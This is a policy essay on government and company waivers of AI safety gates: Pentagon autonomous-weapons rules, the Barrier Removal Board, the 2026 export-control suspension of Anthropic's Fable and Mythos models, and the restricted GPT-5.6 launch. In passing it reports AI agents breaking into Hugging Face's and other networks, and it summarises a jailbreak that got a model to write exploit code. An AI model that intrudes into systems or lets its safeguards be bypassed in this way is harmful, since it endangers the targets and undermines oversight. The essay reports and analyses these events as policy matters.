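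The directive's definitions matter at least as much as its waiver. It does not apply to unarmed platforms or to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". An AI agent that breaks into computers for the military, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's, would need neither the senior review nor a waiver of it. Software that only suggests targets also avoids the review if an operator still chooses which ones to attack. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues for treating the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That would require changing the directive's definition. The proposal makes sense, since a tired operator who approves a hundred suggestions an hour may not be exercising much judgment.

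In June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews afterwards. The update was due by 3 September, but as of early December the department doesn't appear to have published one, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm Crowell & Moring, warned that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask what would protect service members if a revision compressed testing or limited human judgment over the use of force.

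Congress wrote its notice rule to cover "any successor directive", so the rule would still apply if the department replaced the current directive. But the department could narrow the class of weapons that need senior review, or drop the review. It would then have no waivers to report for the weapons no longer covered, and the committees would receive fewer notices while more weapons reached the field without review.

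### The Barrier Removal Board

The widest of these powers comes from a six-page AI strategy memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 for what the administration calls the Department of War. Under the strategy, the department aims to become an "AI-first" force through seven "Pace-Setting Projects" (Department of War, 2026). One of them develops AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another gives the department's three million civilian and military personnel access to commercial models. Project leaders report their progress every month to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering, and the department's AI office measures how fast they deploy. Hegseth also wants the latest commercial models available to the military within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying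 them.

A section headed "Wartime Approach to Blockers" lists obstacles including test and evaluation, certification, contracting, and authorisations to operate, the security approvals that software needs before it can run on a military network. Hegseth told the under secretary to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board "with authority to waive non-statutory requirements" and to pass other obstacles upwards for immediate resolution. Three days later, he gave a speech at SpaceX's headquarters. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that he called the board a "SWAT team", said that barriers such as testing were now "operational risks", and added, "we are blowing up these barriers."

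The board can't waive an act of Congress. For example, federal law bars a major weapons programme from entering full production before it completes operational testing. Congress also keeps adding AI requirements. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, some of which require the department to write standards and frameworks for its own use of AI. But the department's directives and instructions are policy, so the board can waive much of what governs the testing of a commercial model.

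Directive 3000.09 is also policy, so the strategy's wording could let the board waive the directive's testing requirements, which the deputy secretary can't do under the directive's own clause. The department might not have to notify Congress, because the notice rule covers a waiver "under" the directive and the department could argue that the board had acted under the strategy. A committee lawyer could reasonably reply that the heading of the new section refers more broadly to waivers under department "guidance" on autonomous weapons. It would be better to settle the question before anyone relies on such a waiver.

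The strategy also omits nearly all the usual limits on a waiver. It sets no trigger or end date, and the board doesn't have to record its reasons or tell anyone outside the department. The under secretary's position is also awkward. Under the directive, he oversees the testing of autonomous weapons in development and helps decide whether a weapon may enter development at all. Under the strategy, he also receives the monthly speed reports and hosts the board that can remove the tests. This arrangement conflicts with Clinton Rossiter's rule that nobody who will wield emergency powers should decide when to begin using them.

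### The department's case for speed

The department has a serious argument for speed. Hegseth expects military AI to be a race for the foreseeable future, and concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Frontier models go out of date within months, so a testing process designed for ships and missiles could deliver an obsolete model. Delay can also kill soldiers, for example if a model that is better at spotting incoming drones is still waiting for certification. Hegseth wants small teams to put AI in operators' hands and collect their feedback within days, which may well reveal faults that laboratory tests would miss.

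Some evidence suggests that the old approach was too slow. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, as saying the department "has historically not deployed AI to its full potential". GenAI.mil, the site that gives staff access to commercial models, had more than 800,000 users within about a month of its launch in December 2025. People evidently wanted the tools, but the number of users doesn't show whether the tools helped them do their jobs better.

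This argument is strongest where mistakes do little harm and are easy to see. If a model writes a poor summary of a supply report, somebody will notice and the next version may fix it. The argument is much weaker for agents that help choose targets, because the first visible mistake may kill a civilian. The strategy sends both kinds of system to the same board and tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". The 30-day goal has a similar problem, because a public launch suggests that the developer thought the model safe enough for the public but isn't evidence that it will work against an enemy trying to fool it.

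Hegseth's line about imperfect alignment also looks worse now than it did when he signed the strategy, six months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. An army may field such agents before its rivals do and still not control them.

Outside experts mostly worried about what would replace the missing tests. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute asked how confident a commander could be that a model's results were accurate, and whether somebody would have to test it separately before relying on it. Tillipman, a procurement law specialist quoted in WashingtonExec (2026), called the 30-day goal "an extraordinary pace" and pointed out that the strategy doesn't mention compensating controls, the precautions that normally come with a waiver. For example, a unit that skips a test might give the model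 to fifty people instead of five thousand and read its logs every day.

A deeper objection is that the board turns oversight from the default into a negotiable exception. Someone who wanted to skip a test used to have to justify it, but once the secretary has called testing a blocker, the testers have to justify keeping their tests to a monthly meeting. They are poorly placed to do this because the department has been losing acquisition staff through retirements, buyouts and cuts, and waivers need people to judge them. The objection is only partly right, since some of the old requirements surely were useless and nobody had much reason to remove them.

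As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of the board waiving anything. That is weak evidence of restraint, because the board doesn't have to publish its decisions. It may have removed only duplicate forms. It may also have changed how testers behave without waiving anything, since an official who expects to lose at the monthly meeting might not insist on the test. In the guide *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the law firm Holland & Knight told defence contractors to expect shorter timelines for contracting, testing and authorisation.

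### Civilian agencies and disfavoured suppliers

Civilian agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025 to replace the Biden administration's guidance. It sets minimum practices, including testing before use, for "high-impact" AI, which roughly means AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice for a particular use after finding in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical agency operations. The officer must track the waivers and report them to OMB.

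The first ground is hard to object to, since a safety test that makes people less safe should be waived. The second is much more open to interpretation. Suppose a benefits agency has a backlog of a million disability claims and wants a model to sort them, but testing the model on old claims would take six months. The delay would harm people who need the money, but an untested model might wrongly reject thousands of claims. Reasonable officers could disagree about whether six months is an "unacceptable impediment", and the memorandum leaves that decision to whichever officer holds the post.

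That officer has a reason to grant waivers. The White House's *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* (2025) describes chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates", though it also asks them to mitigate the risks of higher-impact AI. Few people would let a hospital's head of drug purchasing decide which drug trials were too burdensome to run, because that person would have a similar conflict of interest.

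NSPM-11 also provides for "limited exceptions", but these concern the termination of contracts, not the waiving of tests. The president told agencies to terminate contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of these policies is that no company should be able to disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. An agency head may keep such a company on for up to a year if national security requires it, and must personally report the decision in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. Testing comes up in these exceptions only as a possible reason for keeping the company.

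The memorandum calls for rigorous testing and orders the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence to submit standard methods for it within 120 days. Oddly, it limits contract exceptions much more tightly than the Barrier Removal Board's waivers. An official can keep buying from a disfavoured company for only a year and must sign a report. The board can waive tests with no time limit and doesn't have to report the waivers to anyone outside the department.

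### When a rival releases first

Companies seldom need a formal waiver, because their rules already depend on someone's judgement. At OpenAI, the leadership judges whether the risks of a model rated High are "sufficiently minimized", though the board of directors can reverse the decision. If the chief executive finds that they are, the model passes under the rule without a waiver, even if the safety group disagrees.

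The competitor clauses are closer to real waivers. OpenAI reserved the right, in its 2025 revision of the framework, to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

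The reasoning behind this is fairly good. If criminals can already get a dangerous tool from one company, a second company achieves less by withholding it. Withholding it may still help, because the second model might be cheaper, easier to use, or good at the steps where the first one fails. OpenAI itself would also be judging the size of the added risk, while a rival was taking its customers.

The requirement to stay ahead of the rival limits the damage. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a careless competitor at 3. OpenAI, or any other careful company with the same clause, could drop to 4 but not to 2. That is better than having no floor, but the least careful company would set it, so one careless release could pull every careful developer with the clause down almost to its own level.

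Anthropic's current promise to delay depends on having a clear lead, so it also ends if a rival catches up. But Anthropic needs extra approval from its board and its trust when it relies heavily on what competitors are doing. Involving more people when the temptation is greatest is a good idea, and the government's clauses could copy it.

Google DeepMind has the least specific rule. Under its 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that reaches a critical level of ability can go on general release only after a corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. The company also warns that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it doesn't list conditions, so outsiders would find it harder to tell whether it had relied on that warning properly.

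| Gate | Who may waive or approve | Trigger | Time limit | Notice | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU conformity assessment (Article 46) | National market surveillance authority | Exceptional reasons, such as public security | While the provider completes the assessment | European Commission and member states | Commission can find the waiver unjustified |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons (Directive 3000.09) | Deputy secretary of defense | "Urgent military need" | None | Congress, within 30 days | None |
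| Pentagon requirements not set by statute | Barrier Removal Board | None | None | None required | None |
| Minimum practices for high-impact AI (M-25-21) | Agency's chief AI officer | Higher overall risk, or an unacceptable impediment to critical operations | No fixed end | Office of Management and Budget | None independent of the White House |
| Contract termination, not a test (NSPM-11) | Agency head | National security requires the relationship | One year | Two presidential advisers, within 30 days | None |
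| OpenAI's safeguards | Leadership, though the board can reverse it | Rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | No fixed end | Public acknowledgement | None required |
| Anthropic's risk assessment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | They find the assessment adequate | No fixed end | Published risk reports | Separate trust, if the case rests on rivals |
| Google DeepMind's safety case | Corporate governance body | It finds the case adequate | No fixed end | Aims to tell governments of serious unmitigated risks | None required |

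### Is a permitted waiver an exception?

When a rule provides for a waiver, the legal order stays in force and the official gets the power from it, so the waiver isn't an exception in Schmitt's full sense. The official is better compared to a commissar, whose mandate is to restore the existing order. For each clause, one can then ask who gave the mandate, what the task is, and when it ends.

Article 46 fits this model well. The legislature names the regulator, the provider has to finish the assessment, and the permission ends when the assessment is finished. The deputy secretary's waiver under Directive 3000.09 fits less well. He has a mandate and, in theory, an urgent need to meet, but he doesn't have to restore the review when the need has passed. Congress will at least see how long he expected the waiver to last.

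Nobody has asked the Barrier Removal Board to restore the old testing rules. Hegseth calls the barriers "vestiges" of earlier technology and earlier ways of fighting, and he wants them removed permanently. In that respect the board resembles Schmitt's sovereign dictatorship, which suspends one order to build another. The comparison is limited, because the secretary can abolish the board, the president can dismiss the secretary, and none of them can lawfully waive a statute. Agamben is more useful here, because officials who act "as if" they were at war have no armistice that would end the exception.

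Schmitt's question about who decides still applies to the triggers, because lawmakers can't list every urgent military need in advance, and "exceptional reasons of public security" is no more precise. The clauses differ in what happens when someone else disagrees. If the Commission finds that a national regulator's reasons weren't exceptional, the regulator has to withdraw the permission. Congress can object to the deputy secretary's decision, but the weapon stays in the field unless he changes his mind or Congress passes a law. If a court ever reviewed his decision and simply accepted his word, the clause would become one of Dyzenhaus's grey holes.

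Everyone can see whether a rival's release has happened, but OpenAI would still have to decide whether the rival's safeguards were "comparable" and whether its own change "meaningfully" added to the risk. The board's power to waive testing has no conditions, not even vague ones, so a judge or senator who objected to a waiver could not point to one the board had failed to meet. Congress could fix part of this with a small change, by extending the 30-day notice to every testing requirement that the board waives.

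## What happened when the US government took control of model releases in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government forced two of Anthropic's models offline and held back the launch of OpenAI's next one. By August it had made this kind of review routine, on terms it kept secret. Congress passed no new law for any of it. The officials blocked or delayed models that had passed their developers' own release gates, whereas people who worry about such gates usually worry that officials will let a dangerous model through.

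### A voluntary order

In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The Trump administration, which had promised to keep government out of AI developers' way, drafted an executive order on early government access to such models. It invited technology executives to a signing ceremony, then cancelled it a few hours beforehand. According to *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026), the cancellation reportedly followed phone calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and other technology leaders, which had led the administration to call it off. One of the objections was that a voluntary review could become a licensing system. On 2 June, twelve days after the cancellation, Trump signed a version that cut the early access period from 90 days to 30.

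Executive Order 14409 gave officials 60 days to create a classified set of tests of how well models can hack, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US signals intelligence agency, decides which models meet it. In the same 60 days, officials had to create a voluntary framework in which developers would let the government try a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it, and would choose those partners together with officials.

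In the text printed in the Federal Register, section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing of new models, and section 5 preserves any authority that agencies already have by law. The order therefore gave agencies no new power to require a licence, but an agency could still require one under an older statute, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

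### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

At 5:21 on Friday afternoon Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter was backed by a threat of criminal charges (PYMNTS, *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*), and the requirement had no end date (HEAL Security, *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for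 everyone.

The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Sacks gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons, which Rozenshtein (2026) sets out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw Fable. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the export controls as a reluctant last resort. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports a separate concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China.

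Anthropic replied the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the jailbreak was narrow. It said the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, and had turned up a few minor ones that were already known. Anthropic also argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so if the government recalled a model over each one, all frontier releases would stop.

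According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later tested the claim that other models could do the same, and reported that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

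The public evidence supports Anthropic's view of how serious this jailbreak was. If a cheap model will write the same exploit, taking Fable offline doesn't keep the exploit from anyone. The government's better argument is that only Fable's safeguards separated the public from Mythos's hacking abilities, so a small flaw in them was worth taking seriously. That is a good reason to demand a repair and perhaps a short pause, but a weaker one for a worldwide ban with no end date.

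Anthropic ran these tests itself, however, and neither of its statements directly addresses the charge that it had refused to act. The government has published even less. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does such assessments. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both Fable's old safeguards and its new ones and agree that both are extraordinarily strong, which complicates Kessler's explanation.

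Some people suspected that the administration was retaliating against Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply chain risk earlier in the year. A federal judge later found that label illegal (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to put export controls on comparable models. The suspicion is reasonable, but within two weeks the administration had also restricted OpenAI, which was on much better terms with it.

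### Is using a model an export?

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require licences for exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually does so through published regulations, but it can also send an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in private that a certain kind of transaction now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once. The department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but the letter to Anthropic covered every foreigner.

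Lutnick cited two provisions:

1. Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.
2. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

The second provision fits badly because it doesn't explain why a Canadian paralegal shouldn't have Fable, even though Chinese military intelligence might well want it. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown finds some factual basis for the worry about foreign spies, but no precedent for using this provision against every foreign person regardless of country.

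It is also unclear whether letting a foreigner use Fable counts as an export. Exports include sending controlled technology abroad and releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States. Lawyers call the second a deemed export, because the law treats it as a shipment to that person's home country. But when a foreigner types a question into Fable, the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers and the user receives only an answer.

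Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the technology. The user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal anything. BIS had also told companies in three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and according to Mayer Brown those opinions are still on its website. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the Commerce Department already had that power.

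The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which somebody asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The second model gains some of the first one's ability, and Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese companies do this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reverse engineering. With a lot of work, engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code that a programmer wrote from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The regulations still don't treat handing over object code as a deemed export, so the essay argues that the chance of distillation shouldn't make giving someone access to a model a deemed export either. The comparison is persuasive as a reading of the rules, though it doesn't show that distillation is harmless.

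Rozenshtein, a law professor at Minnesota, thinks the government's authority is at least plausible. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and some software for cyberattacks is controlled. If Fable told a foreigner how to build such software, the answer might be an export. This avoids the problem about release, because the user does receive the answer.

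But the theory covers only dangerous answers, not every use of the model. To justify a ban on all foreign access, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to block those answers, and that depends on the disputed jailbreak. The Harvard essay also objects that the letter listed the models rather than their answers and didn't specify which controlled items were involved. Rozenshtein also thinks it "far from clear" that remote use is an export, so the two analyses are closer than they first appear. The department relied on a real statute but probably applied it too broadly.

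The government could instead have tried the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents use to impose economic sanctions. A declared national emergency over foreign threats to American communications technology was already in place. The Harvard essay argues that the Act would have been an even weaker legal basis, partly because it protects "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. Still, anyone who calls the letter a state of exception has to explain why officials chose an ordinary statute and declared no emergency.

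Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that had built its platform on Fable, sued the government on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that it asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the directive. It argued that the directive exceeded the government's authority under both the export control act and the emergency powers act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). A week later the department withdrew the controls, which gave Legion most of what it had asked for. Judges usually dismiss a challenge to an order that no longer exists, although they can make an exception when the same dispute is likely to recur and end before a court can rule. There appears to be no public ruling on the case, so the department can use the same legal theory again.

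### Two restricted releases on one day

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of more than 100 American companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could use it. Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but the approved organisations mostly wanted it to defend their own systems, and officials knew who they were. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements "should circumstances change" and the list of users "at any time".

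OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 the same day, but only for about 20 companies. The White House's science and technology office and its Office of the National Cyber Director had asked for the restriction. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. Quartz (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer".

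OpenAI had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, fell below the Critical level in its framework. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the company objected that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default" because it keeps good tools from the people who defend networks, but it went along as the quickest route to a wider launch. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI called its situation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI had received a request rather than an order, but the request came less than two weeks after Anthropic, its main competitor, had lost its best products.

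The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, although it also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic had also promised the government expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and significant computing power for their research. Some of this continued earlier work, and most of it seems useful, but Anthropic was in a poor position to refuse while its best product was offline.

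OpenAI got permission for a broad launch of GPT-5.6 in early July. None of these restrictions affected what developers did with models in-house, which is where the agents that broke into Hugging Face that month were. The early access in the executive order lasts up to 30 days before a planned release to partners, so the period can't be set for a prototype that nobody plans to release.

### A review with unpublished terms

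The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August and showed it to staff from large technology companies. It still had not published the framework by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers. Three people familiar with the policy said it would exempt open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

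That exemption is strange on safety grounds, because Anthropic could switch off Fable within hours, whereas nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. The best defence of it is that open models were less capable than the top American ones, so a test for the most dangerous hacking abilities would seldom have caught them. This defence weakens as open models improve.

There is a decent case for keeping the tests themselves secret, since developers would train their models on published questions and criminals would study published attack methods. Tillipman accepts this but argues that the secrecy goes too far, because it also covers the threshold and leaves no good way to challenge a designation. The order lets officials share their assessments "as appropriate" and gives developers no right they could enforce in court. CAISI had tested models under publicly announced agreements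 with developers before the order, but soon after it, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing on its assessments.

A secret threshold also hides waivers. Anyone who knows that Heron broke into 31 networks and that the limit was 20 can see that somebody waived the rule. If the limit is classified, the public learns only that the government approved a model, not whether the model passed or an official waived the limit. The government could therefore hold back models that failed in June and approve one that failed in December without anyone outside noticing the change.

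Anthropic released its next models on 1 September. Fable 5.1 was generally available, but Mythos 5.1 was limited to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Later that month the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026).

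The administration later withdrew the request, but Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. Before the June launch, the British testers had been among those trying to break Fable's safeguards. American officials may have had a sound reason to secure their own systems first. Even so, the added safety test displaced the British one, at least for a while, and only the British test was run by a public institution independent of the US government.

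On 29 September, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). The first deadlines fall in December. An agreement with developers could in principle address the in-house risks that a release review misses, if it covers evaluations as well as finished products.

### Licensing in practice

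*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the review is voluntary in name only because the administration sets the standard a model must meet, decides who gets it early, and tells the company when it may launch. The article concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It warns mainly that a president could abuse this power, for example by secretly giving a new model to one party's campaign before an election, or by holding back a company's model to help a rival in which he had invested.

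Kessler gave the best evidence for the argument that the programme wasn't really voluntary. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied, according to S&P Global, that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" for holding back the models of developers who skipped the order's process, and that the companies now knew this.

The government is also a very large customer, and Tillipman explains how it could use its purchasing to enforce the review without a licence or a new letter. An agency that buys AI could first give extra credit to bidders whose models have been through the review, then make the review a condition of bidding once most bidders have done so. Contractors who build products on other companies' models would then demand the same of their suppliers. Similarly, the government's security programme for cloud services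 began as guidance, became a practical requirement for selling to agencies, and ended up in a statute.

The system is still not quite licensing, because a developer can lawfully release a model without permission until a letter arrives. A company that doesn't sell to the government and doesn't fear BIS could ignore the whole process. A licensing law would normally also give developers published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right to appeal a refusal. The present system has much of the force of a licence against a handful of big American developers but gives them few of these protections. Anthropic asked on 12 June for a statutory process that would let the government block unsafe releases, so the disagreement is more about the terms of this power than about whether the state should have it.

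### How the four claims fared

The four testable claims drawn from Schmitt and Agamben concerned written limits, a single final authority, outside review, and measures that outlast their emergency. The events of summer 2026 bear on all four, although the government was blocking models rather than waiving a safety gate.

Written limits didn't stop Lutnick, but none of them plainly forbade what he did. The disclaimer in the June order applied only to that order. The limits in export law rested on a natural reading of the word "release" and some old advisory opinions, which a determined official can dispute. An explicit statutory ban, such as "the department may not restrict remote access to software," would have been a much better test of whether written limits can stop an official.

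The law gave the department power over exports, so the letter barred foreigners from using Fable but not Americans. Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. A developer that checked passports could have kept its American customers, so the next letter may achieve much less.

The executive branch made the final decisions in June, but it is hard to say who within it made them. Lutnick signed the letters to Anthropic, while two White House offices made the request to OpenAI. The NSA's director was to decide which models counted as covered. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask, among other things, "who in the administration decides whether access can be restored?" (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Schmitt's question of who decides is a good one here,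 but his answer doesn't much help members of Congress who couldn't identify that person a week into the ban.

Events best supported the claim about outside review. The House members asked for a reply by 26 June, and Kessler answered questions at a hearing after the controls had ended. No judge ruled in time. Other departments didn't have to agree either, because an "is informed" letter doesn't need the formal sign-off they give on licence applications. The export control act also exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the usual route to judicial review. That is very close to what Vermeule means by a black hole, although a company can still argue, as Legion did, that an official went beyond the statute.

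Slow review matters less when the government blocks a model than when it waives a test and the weights get out. If the ban on Fable was a mistake, customers lost access for about two and a half weeks and then got it back.

The last claim depends on what counts as the measure. The controls themselves ended after 18 days, far sooner than most of the emergencies that Agamben discusses. The test proposed earlier was how officials treat the next model, and by that test something did survive, since GPT-5.6 needed approval and US review had become the policy for new frontier models. However, officials had planned a review before the letter, and CAISI had been testing models since 2024, so the emergency didn't create the review. It did show companies what might happen if they declined to take part.

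### Sovereign decision or ordinary regulation?

A follower of Schmitt would point to the evening of 12 June. One official decided that there was a danger, chose the remedy without explaining the danger, and later announced that it was over. The president had signed an order disclaiming mandatory licences ten days earlier, but the order made no difference. This account fairly describes how the decision felt to Anthropic.

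It is less convincing as an account of the law. Lutnick cited provisions that anyone could look up, and a customer took him to court over them. If Anthropic had disobeyed, the government would have needed prosecutors, a judge and probably a jury to punish it. The government required a licence for two products and the rest of American law went on as before, which is far from an exception in Schmitt's full sense.

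Of the three readings, the more ordinary one fits the letter best. On this reading, the department took a broad power that Congress had given it for other purposes and stretched it to cover a new problem. Agencies often do this, and courts sometimes allow it. The letter was unusually aggressive, secret and badly matched to one of its own legal grounds, but lawyers argued about it as they would about any doubtful regulation.

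It works less well for GPT-5.6, because there the government didn't stretch a statute. Two White House offices asked, and OpenAI let officials approve its customers one by one. Agamben's idea of a "force of law" separated from the law fits this surprisingly well, because OpenAI obeyed a request much as if it were a law. His claim that security becomes a normal technique of government, with no emergency declared, fits too, since OpenAI described the preview as a step towards "a repeatable process for future model releases".

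A simpler explanation for OpenAI's behaviour is that it wanted government contracts and a quick launch, and didn't want to receive a letter of its own. Agamben's theory is consistent with this but adds little to it. The theory is more useful for understanding the withdrawn letter, since a measure can keep its force after it has formally ended if everybody remembers it. Kessler was still using the letter in July to explain why companies would cooperate.

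A developer that skipped the review would provide the clearest evidence of whether it is voluntary, but the largest developers have good reasons not to try. If the government did nothing, the review would prove to be voluntary. If BIS sent another letter and the developer fought it, a court might have to decide whether answering a foreigner's question is an export.

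## Could the Pentagon make Anthropic drop its limits?

As of early December 2026, the Pentagon had not made Anthropic drop its limits. It had threatened to compel the company, then blacklisted it and turned to OpenAI, and the two sides had been in court since March. The dispute began months before the June export letter and concerned what the armed forces could do with a model they already had.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

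American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's August ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), one of the two lawsuits, Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and even for offensive hacking. The terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted them for two years, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

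That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Hegseth made this general policy on 9 January 2026. In the strategy memo that created the Barrier Removal Board, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

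A contract that allows any lawful use restricts the Pentagon less than it appears to. Many of the limits on the Pentagon's use of autonomous weapons come from its own policy, which it can rewrite or waive. Each time it loosens that policy, the contract permits more. A ban written into Anthropic's contract would have stayed in place despite those changes.

On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said he had other vendors who would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon shut a supplier out of sensitive systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production for national defence, to make Anthropic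 supply Claude without the limits.

Amodei refused on the Thursday and complained that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. They don't quite contradict each other, because a government can need a product and distrust its maker. But it would be odd for a government to force a company it suspects of sabotage to keep supplying its army.

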